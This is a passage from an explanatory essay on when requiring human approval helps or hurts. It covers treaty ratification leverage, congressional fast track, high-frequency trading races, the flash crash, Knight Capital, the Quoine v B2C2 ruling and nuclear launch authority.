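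The evidence for this pattern is suggestive at best. The estimated difference in how voters' opinions affected the two groups of countries was smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. On vital issues, governments with sceptical voters tended to gain more whether or not they had promised a referendum. Hug and Schulz also did not find the pattern when they measured how far the whole text moved towards each government from the draft to the final version, perhaps because the two versions were almost identical on that measure.

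France announced its referendum on the EU constitutional treaty in July 2004, after the negotiations had ended, so it could hardly have used the vote to win concessions. French and Dutch voters then rejected the treaty, and ratification stalled across the EU. A government that wants leverage from an approval requirement has to announce it while the other side can still change its offer.

### Why Congress gave up amendments

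Trade agreements are particularly difficult for the United States because Congress can alter the laws needed to carry them out. In the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a customs rule that raised duties on certain imports by valuing them at the price of competing American goods. Congress refused to abolish it. Putnam reports that people widely recognized afterwards that piecemeal ratification would discourage other countries from negotiating.

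If Congress can amend a trade agreement, the trading partner has a reason to hold back its best offer. Suppose the partner would accept 40 out of 100 rather than lose the agreement. If it signs a 50-50 split, Congress can rewrite the deal to give the United States 60, and the partner's best response is to accept. A partner that expects this will offer the United States only 40, leaving room for Congress to demand another 10. The president then returns with a poor deal that Congress may reject outright.

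The Trade Act of 1974 addressed this by guaranteeing a vote for or against an agreement, with no amendments. The procedure, known as fast track, has officially been called trade promotion authority since 2002. It also sets a deadline for the vote, which in recent versions is at most 90 days in session after the president submits the bill to put the agreement into effect. To make up for the loss of amendments, the 1974 act set up committees of private-sector representatives to advise the negotiators while the terms were still open.

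The ban on amendments lets a partner make its best offer without Congress treating it as the starting point for a second negotiation. The deadline guards against congressional leaders refusing to schedule a vote until they get further concessions. Neither rule guarantees approval, so American negotiators can still warn that a bad deal will fail.

Members of Congress lose some leverage when they can't amend an agreement. A member who can amend it may hold out for a small improvement, but in a straight vote the alternative is no agreement at all. Putnam quotes Congresswoman Lynn Martin, who was worried about a tax reform bill in 1986 but said the choice was between it and the death of reform. Ruling out amendments thus enlarges the win-set, the range of deals that would be ratified, which reassures trading partners that fewer deals will fail.

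Congress can also withdraw the deadline for a vote, since each chamber controls its own procedures. In 2008, the House of Representatives suspended the deadline for an agreement with Colombia, which Congress did not approve until 2011. The authority is temporary too, and the version passed in 2015 lapsed in July 2021. A trading partner must therefore judge whether the promised vote will still be available when the talks end.

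America's partners may have constraints of their own. *Domestic and International Asymmetries in US-EU Trade Negotiations* (2000), which examines the farm talks of 1986 to 1993 in detail, attributes the EU's frequent successes against the United States to the limits EU institutions place on their negotiators. If this explanation is right, needing approval from Congress did not give the Americans an advantage over a counterpart with less freedom to concede.

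The same problem would arise in the copper negotiation if the manager could rewrite a deal after the agents had agreed on it. The supplier's agent would hold back its best price to leave room for the manager's demands. It would have less reason to do this if the manager had to say yes or no by noon, though the supplier would still have to wait until then.

### What the other side has to believe and accept

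The other side must believe that the approving body might refuse. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the US Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. President Carter also wrote to Panama's leader that further American concessions would endanger ratification. But a negotiator whose legislature would readily approve a deal also has good reason to issue such warnings. Putnam quotes a British diplomat who called complaining about domestic limits "the natural thing to say at the beginning of a tough negotiation". The warnings are more persuasive if the other side can check them against the legislature's public statements or votes.

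The other side must also believe that the ratifying body will approve a reasonable deal. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, American officials tried to persuade other governments that domestic opposition severely limited what Carter could promise on energy, but that he could deliver whatever he did promise. If the other governments had believed only the first point, they would have had little reason to make concessions in return.

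The other side must also find it worthwhile to wait. Governments signed the Amsterdam Treaty in October 1997, and it took effect in May 1999, after France became the last to ratify it. The other governments could wait because they had no alternative partner for reforming the EU. Treaties therefore provide little evidence about markets where the slow side is easy to replace.

Finally, the other side must not be able to bind itself first. If the foreign government in the earlier example had already made it impossible to accept less than 50, a home legislature that insisted on 65 would prevent a deal. A legislature's known minimum works better here than an approval that a person gives during the negotiation, because it exists before the talks start. In the copper model, suppose the manufacturer's agent can accept 50 or more on the spot but needs approval for anything less from a board that the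 supplier knows would refuse. A supplier that bound itself to 60 would get nothing, however fast its agent acted.

This would weaken the prisoner's dilemma over keeping the rule, since a manufacturer that kept the rule when its supplier had dropped it would get 50 instead of 40, and would get only 48 if it dropped the rule too. But the supplier could respond by announcing a minimum of its own before the next negotiation. The two companies would then race to announce a limit first, and their boards and managers would have time to take part.

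The supplier might also try to persuade the approving body to give way. Schelling noticed that the house buyer's bet had this weakness, since the seller could look for the third party and offer him money to release the buyer. The bet worked better if the third party was hard to reach, and a purchasing manager is much easier to reach than a legislature in recess.

### Whether an approver who never refuses is useless

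A body that approves everything therefore seems to give its negotiator no leverage. The simple example supports this, since a legislature that accepts 30 leaves an even split unchanged. The results for referendums with supportive voters support it too. The inference is sound if the other side knows that the body will accept any deal, but much weaker if the only evidence is that the body has never refused one.

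All fifteen member states ratified the Amsterdam Treaty, but by then the negotiators had dropped about half of the proposals. Hug and König argue that the negotiators did this partly to make ratification safe. If negotiators knew exactly what each legislature would accept, they would never submit a deal that any of them would reject. The legislatures would then approve every deal because their preferences had already shaped it.

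A ratifier can have influence even when it prefers every possible deal to none. Humphreys, in *Strategic Ratification*, criticises earlier models for assuming that a ratifier always treats a proposal as the last one. In practice, a refusal may reopen the negotiations, so a ratifier can turn down an acceptable deal in the hope of a better one. In Humphreys' model, two negotiators take turns making offers, and an offer becomes a deal only if the other negotiator and the ratifier both accept it. Everyone loses something by waiting for another round.

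One example involves dividing a dollar, with the ratifier receiving a small fraction of the second negotiator's share. Let d be the value that the first negotiator places on getting the same deal one round later, as a fraction of its value now. Let p be the corresponding figure for the second negotiator or the ratifier, whichever is more patient. The first negotiator, who makes the opening offer, then offers the second

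p(1 − d)/(1 − dp)

If two negotiators are dividing a dollar and each round of delay cuts its value to them by 10 per cent, the second negotiator gets about 47 cents without a ratifier. Adding a ratifier for whom each round cuts the value by only 1 per cent raises the offer to about 91 cents. The ratifier never prefers failure to a deal, but it loses little by waiting for a better one. If the ratifier receives no part of the dollar, it has no reason to hold out and the effect disappears.

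A ratifier's patience can also hurt both negotiators. In another of Humphreys' examples, one negotiator has to placate a patient ratifier with a concession on an issue where the two negotiators agree. The need for approval lowers their payoffs from 9 and 10 to 8.3 and 9.7.

The leverage from requiring human sign-off depends on being able to return to the bargaining table. A purchasing manager could use it against a supplier who will make another offer tomorrow, but not against one whose only offer lapses tonight. It also depends on the manager reading the terms. A supplier who suspects the manager signs without reading could test this by adding a slightly worse delivery clause to a routine contract. If the manager signs it, the supplier can ask for more next time.

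## How stock markets dropped approval of each trade

Governments could wait nineteen months for every member state to ratify the Amsterdam Treaty because no other country could sign in their place. On a stock exchange, almost anyone can accept an offer and the first to accept gets it, so a trader who stops to ask permission is not guaranteed the price they saw.

As late as the early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks handled most financial trades, so somebody approved each one without any rule requiring it. Computers have since taken over in almost every major market. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, consider this a clear gain for investors on the whole because trading became cheaper, though most of the saving seems to have come by the mid-2000s. Firms kept competing on speed, which they measured in thousandths of a second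 in about 2010 and in millionths and even billionths a decade later. They stopped approving trades one at a time without a regulator ordering it, because a firm that kept doing so could no longer offer competitive prices.

### The race to reach an outdated price

A market-maker is a firm that offers to buy and sell the same share all day and earns the small gap between its two prices. Suppose one is offering shares in London at £10.00 when share prices jump in Chicago, making the London shares worth £10.02. Until the market-maker cancels its offer, anyone can buy at £10.00 and make 2p a share at its expense. The market-maker's computer sends a cancellation, its rivals' computers send orders to buy, and the exchange acts on whichever message it processes first. Economists call the rivals' attempt to buy at the old price latency arbitrage.

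*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) blames the race for speed on the design of exchanges, which handle messages one at a time in order of arrival. The rule dates from trading floors, where people could apply it only roughly, but computers apply it exactly. Even if every firm gets the news at the same instant and owns the same equipment, one message has to come first, and its sender takes the whole profit. Firms therefore pay for microwave links, undersea cables and space next to exchanges. The paper estimated that one such trade, between futures on the S&P 500 share index and a fund that tracks the same index, was worth about $75 million a year.

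If five equally fast firms race, each can expect to win one time in five. A firm that has to wait for a person to approve each trade never wins, and it loses money whenever its own offer is the outdated one.

Ordinary exchange data record only the orders that succeed, so for years nobody could say how common these races were. Aquilina and colleagues obtained the London Stock Exchange's full message traffic for 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015. The sample contained 2.2 billion messages, according to the NBER's summary of the study, *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. The messages included failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel, so the researchers could see who lost each race as well as who won. They worked out what winning was worth by comparing the price in the race with the market price shortly afterwards.

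Aquilina and colleagues found an average of 537 races a day, about one a minute, in the shares of each of the hundred largest companies. The winner most often beat the first loser by five to ten millionths of a second. A person who took one second to approve an order would be late by at least a hundred thousand times that margin. Races made up about 22 per cent of trading volume in those shares, and six firms won 82 per cent of the races.

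The average race was worth only about £2, and a fifth of them lost money for the winner within a second. The hundred companies together had more than a hundred races a minute, worth roughly £107,000 a day. The researchers estimate the total at stake in the world's stock markets at around $5 billion a year, although they extrapolate from one exchange in one autumn. Approving each trade would be a poor use of attention even if there were time, because almost none of them matters individually. A firm gets into trouble when thousands of trades go wrong in the same direction.

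A market-maker that wanted to keep human approval could protect itself by widening the gap between its buying and selling prices, so that other traders could not profit from its offers after small price movements elsewhere. But customers would then go to competitors with better prices. The market-maker was in the same position as the copper manufacturer that kept its sign-off rule after its supplier had dropped its own.

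Investors who hold shares for years are less exposed. Most trading takes place outside races, and by the study's estimate, races cost other traders about £5 on a trade of £100,000. A pension fund manager can still decide in person whether to sell. But carrying out a large sale by hand is slow, so the manager will often approve the total and let a program handle the individual orders.

### Twenty minutes on 6 May 2010

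One such sale set off the flash crash. An investment company decided to sell $4.1 billion worth of E-Minis, futures contracts that track the S&P 500, according to *Flash Crash report released* (2010). CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) notes that the press widely identified the seller as the asset manager Waddell & Reed, though the official report did not name it.

The seller could have used an intermediary or had staff enter the orders by hand. It chose a program designed to account for 9 per cent of trading volume, with no limit on price or time. The Los Angeles Times (2010) reported that no person was involved once the program was running.

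A person had therefore approved the sale through a mandate, but the mandate's only limit tied the pace of selling to the market's trading volume. If the market trades 10,000 contracts in a minute, such a program sells about 900. If volume triples because fast firms are passing contracts back and forth, it sells about 2,700, even if no new buyers have appeared.

The program started at 2:32 p.m., on a day when fears about European debt had already pushed share prices down. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, according to *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, from the derivatives news service FOW. Excluding short-term traders, net sellers sold about 80,000 contracts over the same period, while net buyers bought only about 50,000. Between 2:41 and the end of 2:44, the price fell by about 3 per cent. Some high-frequency firms' programs stopped trading, which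 left even fewer buyers.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in E-Minis for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover. The seller's program kept selling until 2:51, as the price rose.

Anyone with a trading screen could see the price falling, and thirteen minutes passed between the first sale and the pause. That is long enough for a person to stop a program, but only if they are watching it and know when to intervene. The mandate did not specify this, but a minimum price would have done so, and a computer could have enforced it without waiting for a person.

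A separate crisis in individual shares began at about 2:45. Market-makers had to offer to buy and sell at all times, and many did so with stub quotes, prices so far from the market that they never expected a trade. When other orders disappeared, some sales went through at these prices. According to the regulators' final report, quoted in *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), a market can cope when one participant withdraws, but prices can break down when many leave together. Each firm that switched off its program may have been acting prudently, but their combined withdrawal made the crash worse.

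### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in the software that sent its orders to exchanges. At the time, Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what Knight's staff could see as the morning went on.

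The trouble began days earlier, when Knight started installing new code on eight servers on 27 July. A technician missed one of them, and no second technician checked the installation. The missed server still contained an old feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned it on. Power Peg was meant to break up a customer's order into smaller ones and stop when it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, Knight had moved the function that counted those shares to another part of the system and had not tested Power Peg again.

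At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began sending emails to a group of staff that mentioned Power Peg and an error. It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30, and nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived. Staff had the information to prevent the loss almost an hour and a half before trading began.

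After the market opened, the eighth server received customers' orders and sent out smaller orders without stopping. Senior staff soon noticed a large position building up in one of the firm's internal accounts. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block further orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limits, so users had to remember them, and the screen lagged when trading was heavy. Because several systems fed the same account, staff could not quickly tell where the shares were coming from.

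Technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This made the problem worse by activating Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no instructions telling its technicians when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing $3.15 billion of others it had sold without owning. Its loss averaged about $10 million for each minute the system ran.

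Nobody could have approved those trades individually, since they came at an average of roughly 1,500 a second. Human approval would have been practical during the installation a few days earlier, when the firm was not racing a rival. The SEC concluded that a second check of the installation could have revealed that a server had been missed and prevented the episode.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data after the market opened and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm tightened the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

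### What took the place of approval

The SEC had adopted a rule to prevent this kind of accident in November 2010, and Knight was breaking it. Rule 15c3-5 requires a broker with direct market access to have automatic controls that block certain orders before they reach the market. These are orders that would put the firm or a customer over a preset credit or capital limit, orders outside set ranges of price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

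These limits work like a mandate, and a computer checks each order against them faster than any person could. Because the rule applies to every broker with market access, complying does not put a firm behind its competitors. The capital limit also applies to the firm's total exposure, which a person approving orders one by one would probably lose track of.

The rule still requires one human signature: each year, the chief executive must certify that the firm's controls comply. Knight's chief executive signed in March 2012, five months before the loss, and did not notice that the document certified only that Knight had "processes" in place. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements for the report on which it was based. They all believed that the firm complied. Approving the whole system instead of individual orders gives the signer plenty of time, but the certification is reliable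 only if someone has looked for the right faults. Knight's reviews had mostly confirmed that its existing controls worked and had not considered what would happen if the order-sending software malfunctioned.

Trading halts give people time to decide what to do while the market is open. Two weeks after the flash crash, Schapiro (2010), who then chaired the SEC, told a Senate committee that the regulator was working with exchanges on pauses for individual shares. PLANADVISER's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* describes the first version, a six-month trial in which trading in an S&P 500 company's shares stopped for five minutes if the price had moved by 10 per cent in the previous five minutes. When an exchange stops trading for everyone, a firm's staff can ask a manager what to do without losing trades to rivals, as they would if the firm stopped on its own.

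Only a sudden change in price triggers this kind of halt. Knight's trades helped to move 37 stocks by more than 10 per cent, but a price that drifts that far over 45 minutes may never move enough within five minutes to trigger one. Halts are also of little use when the quantity is wrong but the price looks normal.

Exchanges can also cancel trades they consider clearly erroneous. After the flash crash, they cancelled nearly 21,000, according to PLANADVISER. This protects people who sold at absurd prices, but it can hurt those who bought. Suppose a trader buys a share for $5 during a crash and sells it for $38 a few minutes later. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the trader has sold a share they no longer own and must buy another, perhaps for $40. Traders who fear this have a reason to stay out of a falling market, when buyers are most needed. Fixed price thresholds known in advance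 reduce the problem because buyers can tell which trades will stand.

### Slowing everyone down

Budish and colleagues proposed a way to end the race. An exchange would collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then hold an auction in which everyone trades at a single price, instead of handling orders one by one. In the earlier example, rivals who wanted the £10.00 shares would gain nothing by arriving first. They would have to outbid each other, and the price would rise to about £10.02.

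The market-maker would also have until the end of the period to cancel. If its computer were a thousandth of a second slower than its rivals', the market-maker would be at risk only when news arrived in the last thousandth of a second of the period, or one time in a hundred. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending latency arbitrage would reduce investors' cost of trading by 17 per cent.

Other exchanges have proposed speed bumps, which briefly delay orders before processing them. A delay that applies equally to every message does not change who arrives first, so some designs delay only orders that accept an existing offer, giving whoever made the offer time to withdraw it. Regulators have ruled on a few of these proposals, but by 2021 they had reached no general agreement on what to do about high-frequency trading.

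Neither idea would bring back human approval as proposed. In a letter to the American futures regulator, Budish and colleagues argued that frequent auctions stay within "the limits of computers". People are much slower, so a manager who needs thirty seconds to approve an order would miss three hundred auctions. The same method could protect a manager if the auctions were several minutes apart, but an exchange that did this alone would probably lose business. In the United States, the same share can trade on sixteen exchanges and more than fifty other venues, so all of them would have to slow down together.

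### A reversal the next morning

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Singapore's highest court, the Court of Appeal, considered whether people can undo what their programs agreed overnight. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market-maker. On 13 April 2017, its staff changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that read prices from other exchanges. The program stopped making new offers to trade ether for bitcoin. Someone had disabled the automatic warning that should have reported the problem, and the supply of offers dwindled for six days.

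Around midnight on 19 April, Quoine's system calculated that two customers might not be able to repay the ether they had borrowed. It automatically placed orders to buy ether for them at the best price available. The best remaining offers came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software used a fallback price when it had too little market data. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had set that price at 10 bitcoin per ether. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In thirteen trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether that would normally have fetched about 12 bitcoin.

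At 6:15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine to report a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and took the bitcoin back from B2C2's account. B2C2 sued, and the court held by four votes to one that Quoine had broken its contract.

Quoine's terms stated that a trade was irreversible once the system had filled the order. Quoine relied on a separate page of its website warning that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". The majority held that this warning was not part of the contract, because Quoine had posted it without telling customers that their terms had changed. The warning would not have covered these trades anyway, since both sides' programs had placed the orders they were meant to place. The majority also refused to read the warning as letting Quoine cancel any trade it considered unreasonable.

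Quoine's other main argument was mistake. A court in Singapore can set aside a contract if one side was mistaken about a basic term and the other knew it. It may also do so if the other side should have known and behaved unconscionably. But the programs made these contracts without anyone being aware of them, so the majority looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew from the time he wrote the software until the trades took place. It asked whether he chose the fallback price knowing, or with reason to know, that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and whether he meant to profit from that. The trial judge had found that he chose it mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions. In the majority's view, the customers had wrongly assumed that Quoine's platform would work properly, which was not a mistake about the terms of the trades.

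The majority also pointed out that the traders had chosen a system in which they would learn of their contracts only after they were made. They had not bargained for a right to "review, confirm or invalidate" the results, and the court would not add one later.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market. The only possible answer was that something had gone badly wrong, and Boonen's email showed that he had realized this at once. Mance thought the majority's test was artificial, because a programmer can hardly know in advance that every trade at a given price will be a mistake. He would have allowed the cancellation as long as it did not harm third parties who had relied on the trades.

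Mance's test seems fairer on these facts, and it would have put few ordinary trades in doubt, because trades at 250 times the market price are rare. The majority's test makes it easier for traders to know whether a deal is final, but it also gives them a reason not to watch their programs too closely. A trader who notices the other side's mistake before the contract forms and lets the program continue may lose the contract. The law limits this incentive by treating deliberate blindness as knowledge. Both opinions concerned programs that always respond the same way to the same input. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that could be said to have a mind of its own.

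### When cancelling afterwards can replace approval

Quoine's staff needed customers to have agreed, before the trades, that Quoine could cancel them. A stock exchange that publishes its rules on erroneous trades has such a right, and everyone who trades there accepts the risk of a reversal. It also helps if whoever decides on a cancellation has nothing to gain from it. Quoine had caused the breakdown and might have had to bear part of the loss, which gave B2C2 good reason to distrust its judgment.

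The mistake must also be recognisable afterwards from the terms of the deal. A price 250 times too high is obvious, but many of Knight's trades were at ordinary prices, and the firms on the other side had done nothing unusual. Exchanges could not have cancelled them all without taking sound trades away from thousands of people, so Knight was left with the positions and the loss.

Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had already sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. Quoine could change the balance in B2C2's account but could not undo those sales. A person who reviews trades each morning may catch an obvious mistake in time if the goods are still in a warehouse, but may be far too late if programs resell the assets within minutes.

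Cancelling works better for trades than for the commitments Schelling described. A share trade is still useful to both sides if there is a small chance it will be reversed. But if a manager can cancel a threat or a price limit in the morning, a rival may wait until then. Some acts, such as a missile launch, cannot be undone at all.

The copper manufacturer could ask its supplier for a clause that lets either side cancel before noon if the agreed price is more than 20 per cent away from the published market price. Most suppliers would probably accept this, since it protects them as well. The clause would protect the manufacturer from a misplaced decimal point, but not from a supplier who offers copper at 4 per cent below the market price and delivers it late, because the price would not show the agent's mistake.

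## Why nuclear launch decisions have stayed with people

Nobody can call back a ballistic missile after launch, whereas an exchange can cancel a mistaken trade the next morning. In the United States, only the president may order the use of nuclear weapons, and this sign-off rule has lasted for decades even though an attack could arrive within half an hour. The rule is stricter now than it was for most of the Cold War. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, notes that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave military commanders wide authority in advance to use the weapons. The government cut back this mandate at the end of the Cold War because it weakened civilian control.

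### From warning to launch order

A missile fired from the other side of the world takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one fired from a closer submarine takes about 15. Satellites detect the heat of a launch, and ground radars track the missile later in its flight. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study ordered by Congress, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) explain that analysts check a warning by asking whether the data look real and whether the international situation makes an attack plausible. Analysts treat a threat as confirmed only if two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared, have detected it. Welna (2017) reported for American public radio that the early-warning team in Colorado has three minutes to decide whether an apparent attack is real.

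Officers then hold a conference call, which they can end if the alarm is false or extend to the president if it isn't. Blair, a former missile launch officer, writes that in the most urgent cases the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, may brief the president in as little as 30 seconds, and the president may then have six minutes or less to decide. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites a similar estimate by outside analysts, who give the president less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose.

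A military aide, always nearby, carries the war plans, including a one-page diagram of the main options. The president picks one and proves his identity with a code, which takes a few seconds. The Pentagon's war room sends the order straight to the launch crews in a couple of minutes, and crews in underground control centres complete their checklist in little more than a minute. Up to 400 missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's decision. Nobody else has to agree, and the defence secretary may give advice if asked but does not confirm the order.

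Three minutes of assessment, a 30-second briefing, six minutes of deliberation and five minutes to launch add up to 14.5 minutes. That leaves about 15 minutes to detect the incoming missiles and get people on the line if the missiles come from the other side of the world, but only half a minute if they come from a nearby submarine. The total is rough because the figures come from different scenarios and staff would shorten some steps in an emergency.

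### What a president can learn in that time

In those minutes, the president can learn roughly how large the attack appears, whether both kinds of sensor agree, and whether anything in the news would explain it. He gets most of this by voice or video call. Chambers and colleagues thought this might fall short of the visual aids presidents have for other emergencies, such as hurricane models, and noted that the Air Force was developing something better. He can learn much less about what the attacker intends or how it would react to each of his options. He may also have few people to ask. Blair reports that in exercises and in real incidents involving North Korea and other countries, notice of the call often failed to reach key advisers in time, and sometimes none of them joined.

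Such a short deadline can turn approval into rubber-stamping. Blair quotes General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who described "a system structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch". Officers call this jamming the president. Chambers and colleagues are less alarmed. They write that launching is never the default, that the president can always wait, and that several administrations have had a policy of not relying on a launch before the enemy's warheads land. But a president may find it hard to wait if everyone else on the call has rehearsed an immediate launch. Chambers and colleagues also found that most of the senior people likely to advise a president had had minimal exposure to the process.

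Staff have recognised every known false warning as false before a president had to make this choice. In 1979, for example, somebody loaded a test scenario of a Soviet attack into the warning system, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip made the system display an attack. Blair adds that warnings have since become harder to check, because other countries launch more missiles, and that staff notified presidents of ambiguous threats on several occasions in the decade or so before 2018.

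### The false alarm of 26 September 1983

The best-known false alarm happened in the Soviet Union. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. The computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Tensions were already high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard less than four weeks earlier. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false.

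Petrov later gave several reasons for reporting a false alarm. He expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, he did not trust the new satellite system, and the ground radars showed nothing. The last reason was weak at first, because the radars could not have seen American missiles until several minutes after launch. He told interviewers he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even. The investigation concluded that the satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket exhaust.

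Yury Votintsev, the retired general who had commanded the Soviet missile defence forces, made the incident public in the 1990s. His account supports the main facts: the alarm, Petrov's report and the faulty satellite reading. Petrov's thinking is known only from recollections he gave years later. The evidence does not establish that he single-handedly prevented a nuclear war, as is commonly claimed. He had no authority to launch anything, and in 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations stated that neither country would have considered a launch on data from a single system. If he had reported a real attack, his superiors would have had a few minutes to decide while the radars still showed nothing, and nobody knows what they would have done.

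A machine programmed to launch whenever the satellite system reported an attack with high confidence would have started a war that night, unless it also required confirmation from radar. Petrov had an advantage over both kinds of machine because he could consider whether an attack with five missiles made sense, which nobody had programmed the system to do. He also had no approval fatigue, because such alarms were extremely rare.

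### A Soviet system for retaliating without leaders

Soviet leaders also worried that an American strike on Moscow might kill everyone with the authority to retaliate. To guard against this, they built Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. Its rockets would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to missiles whose ordinary communications had failed.

Most of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from Blair, who described it publicly in 1993, and from former Soviet officers who had worked on nuclear command systems, such as Valery Yarynich. In their account, the leadership would switch Perimeter on during a crisis. The system would then use light, radiation and seismic sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and check whether it had lost contact with the General Staff. If both conditions held, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker.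 People would therefore act at two points, when leaders switched the system on and when the officers fired the rockets. Designers also considered a version without the officers, often called the Dead Hand, but these accounts suggest the leadership rejected it. Other accounts describe Perimeter itself as capable of running automatically, and no public document shows which description is correct. The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but not how much it left to people.

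According to Yarynich, the officers in the bunker had their leaders' prior approval to retaliate under stated conditions, and they would have had nobody left to consult. Britain deals with the same problem without sensors. Each new prime minister writes letters telling the commanders of the country's nuclear-armed submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government, and the letters stay locked on board.

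Yarynich argued that Perimeter made a hasty launch less likely. A Soviet leader who received an ambiguous warning could switch the system on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. If this is right, giving up some human control at the last stage protected human judgment at an earlier and more dangerous one. But the Soviet Union kept the system secret, so it could not deter the American government.

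### Whether an automatic threat deters better

A threat to retaliate automatically should be more credible than one that depends on a leader, who might survive an attack and see no point in killing millions more people. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that automated nuclear threats may gain credibility because they reduce human control. However, the respondents were reacting to hypothetical crises, so their own country was not at risk.

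How much automation's extra credibility matters depends on the threat. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 from a surprise strike if its victim did nothing, and lose 1,000 if the victim retaliated. It should hold back whenever it puts the chance of retaliation above about 1 per cent. A leader who would probably retaliate already deters this attacker, so replacing that leader with a machine that was certain to retaliate would not change its decision. Automation would matter more for a threat that few people believe, such as one to start a nuclear war over a border village, but a leader who automated that threat would be risking catastrophe for something worth much less.

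The main argument against automating retaliation is the risk of an accidental launch. Suppose that automation cut the chance of a deliberate attack from 1 in 1,000 each year to 1 in 2,000, and that a mistaken launch would be as disastrous as an attack. Automation would then be worthwhile only if it added less than one mistaken launch every 2,000 years. With two serious false alarms a year, the machine would have to misread fewer than one in 4,000. Nobody could establish that by testing, because engineers have no real nuclear attacks to compare with the false alarms. People also make mistakes under pressure, but they can stop when something looks odd. If both sides automated retaliation, a mistaken launch by one would be a real attack and would trigger the other's system.

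Leaders also have a selfish reason to refuse automatic launch systems. They would have to authorise a system that takes the decision away from them, and few presidents or general secretaries have wanted less control over their arsenals.

### Forces that can wait

The pressure to decide within minutes comes mostly from missiles in silos. An enemy knows where they are, they cannot move, and a president who waits may lose them. Bombers can take off or move to another base with enough warning, and submarines on patrol are very hard to find. Blair writes that the submarine force "can patiently wait for months for direction from higher authority".

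By Blair's figures, a president who waited could lose up to roughly 400 warheads, since the United States has about 400 missiles in silos, each with a single warhead. Two submarines on patrol in the Pacific could still fire about 200, and others are in the Atlantic. An attacker would therefore face devastating retaliation whether or not the president launched the silo missiles in time. The submarines also have time to check an order, which a silo crew with warheads minutes away would hardly have. Blair writes that if a launch order arrived without any earlier rise in alert, the submarines would surface to confirm that it was valid.

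Submarines help only if someone survives to give the order and can reach them. Blair therefore gives high priority to protecting communications, as do Chambers and colleagues. Without that protection, a president might launch early for fear of being unable to launch later. The same fear led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter.

Blair would scrap the silo missiles and give up launching on warning. Chambers and colleagues would keep the option, because an attacker that expects to find the missiles still in their silos may be more tempted to strike. But by their own account, Russia would almost certainly fail to destroy most of the American arsenal unless it learned to track submarines, so the option seems to add little. They also consider a mistaken mass launch extremely unlikely, so the dispute depends on comparing two small probabilities that nobody can measure. Congress has chosen to keep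 the missiles. According to FAS's *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, the annual defence act signed in December 2025 permanently requires at least 400 deployed silo missiles, a minimum that earlier acts had renewed each year.

### How far this remedy carries over

Submarines give a president time to decide because a response tomorrow would be almost as effective as one today. The copper manufacturer can gain time in a similar way by keeping a month's stock. If the purchasing manager is asleep when the supplier offers forty tonnes at 4 per cent off, the company loses a discount worth the price of 1.6 tonnes, but the factory keeps running. A second supplier or a contract that fixes the price of later purchases would also reduce the loss from waiting. A company with offline copies of its data can take days to decide how to answer a cyberattack, because the attacker cannot destroy its ability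 to recover in the meantime.

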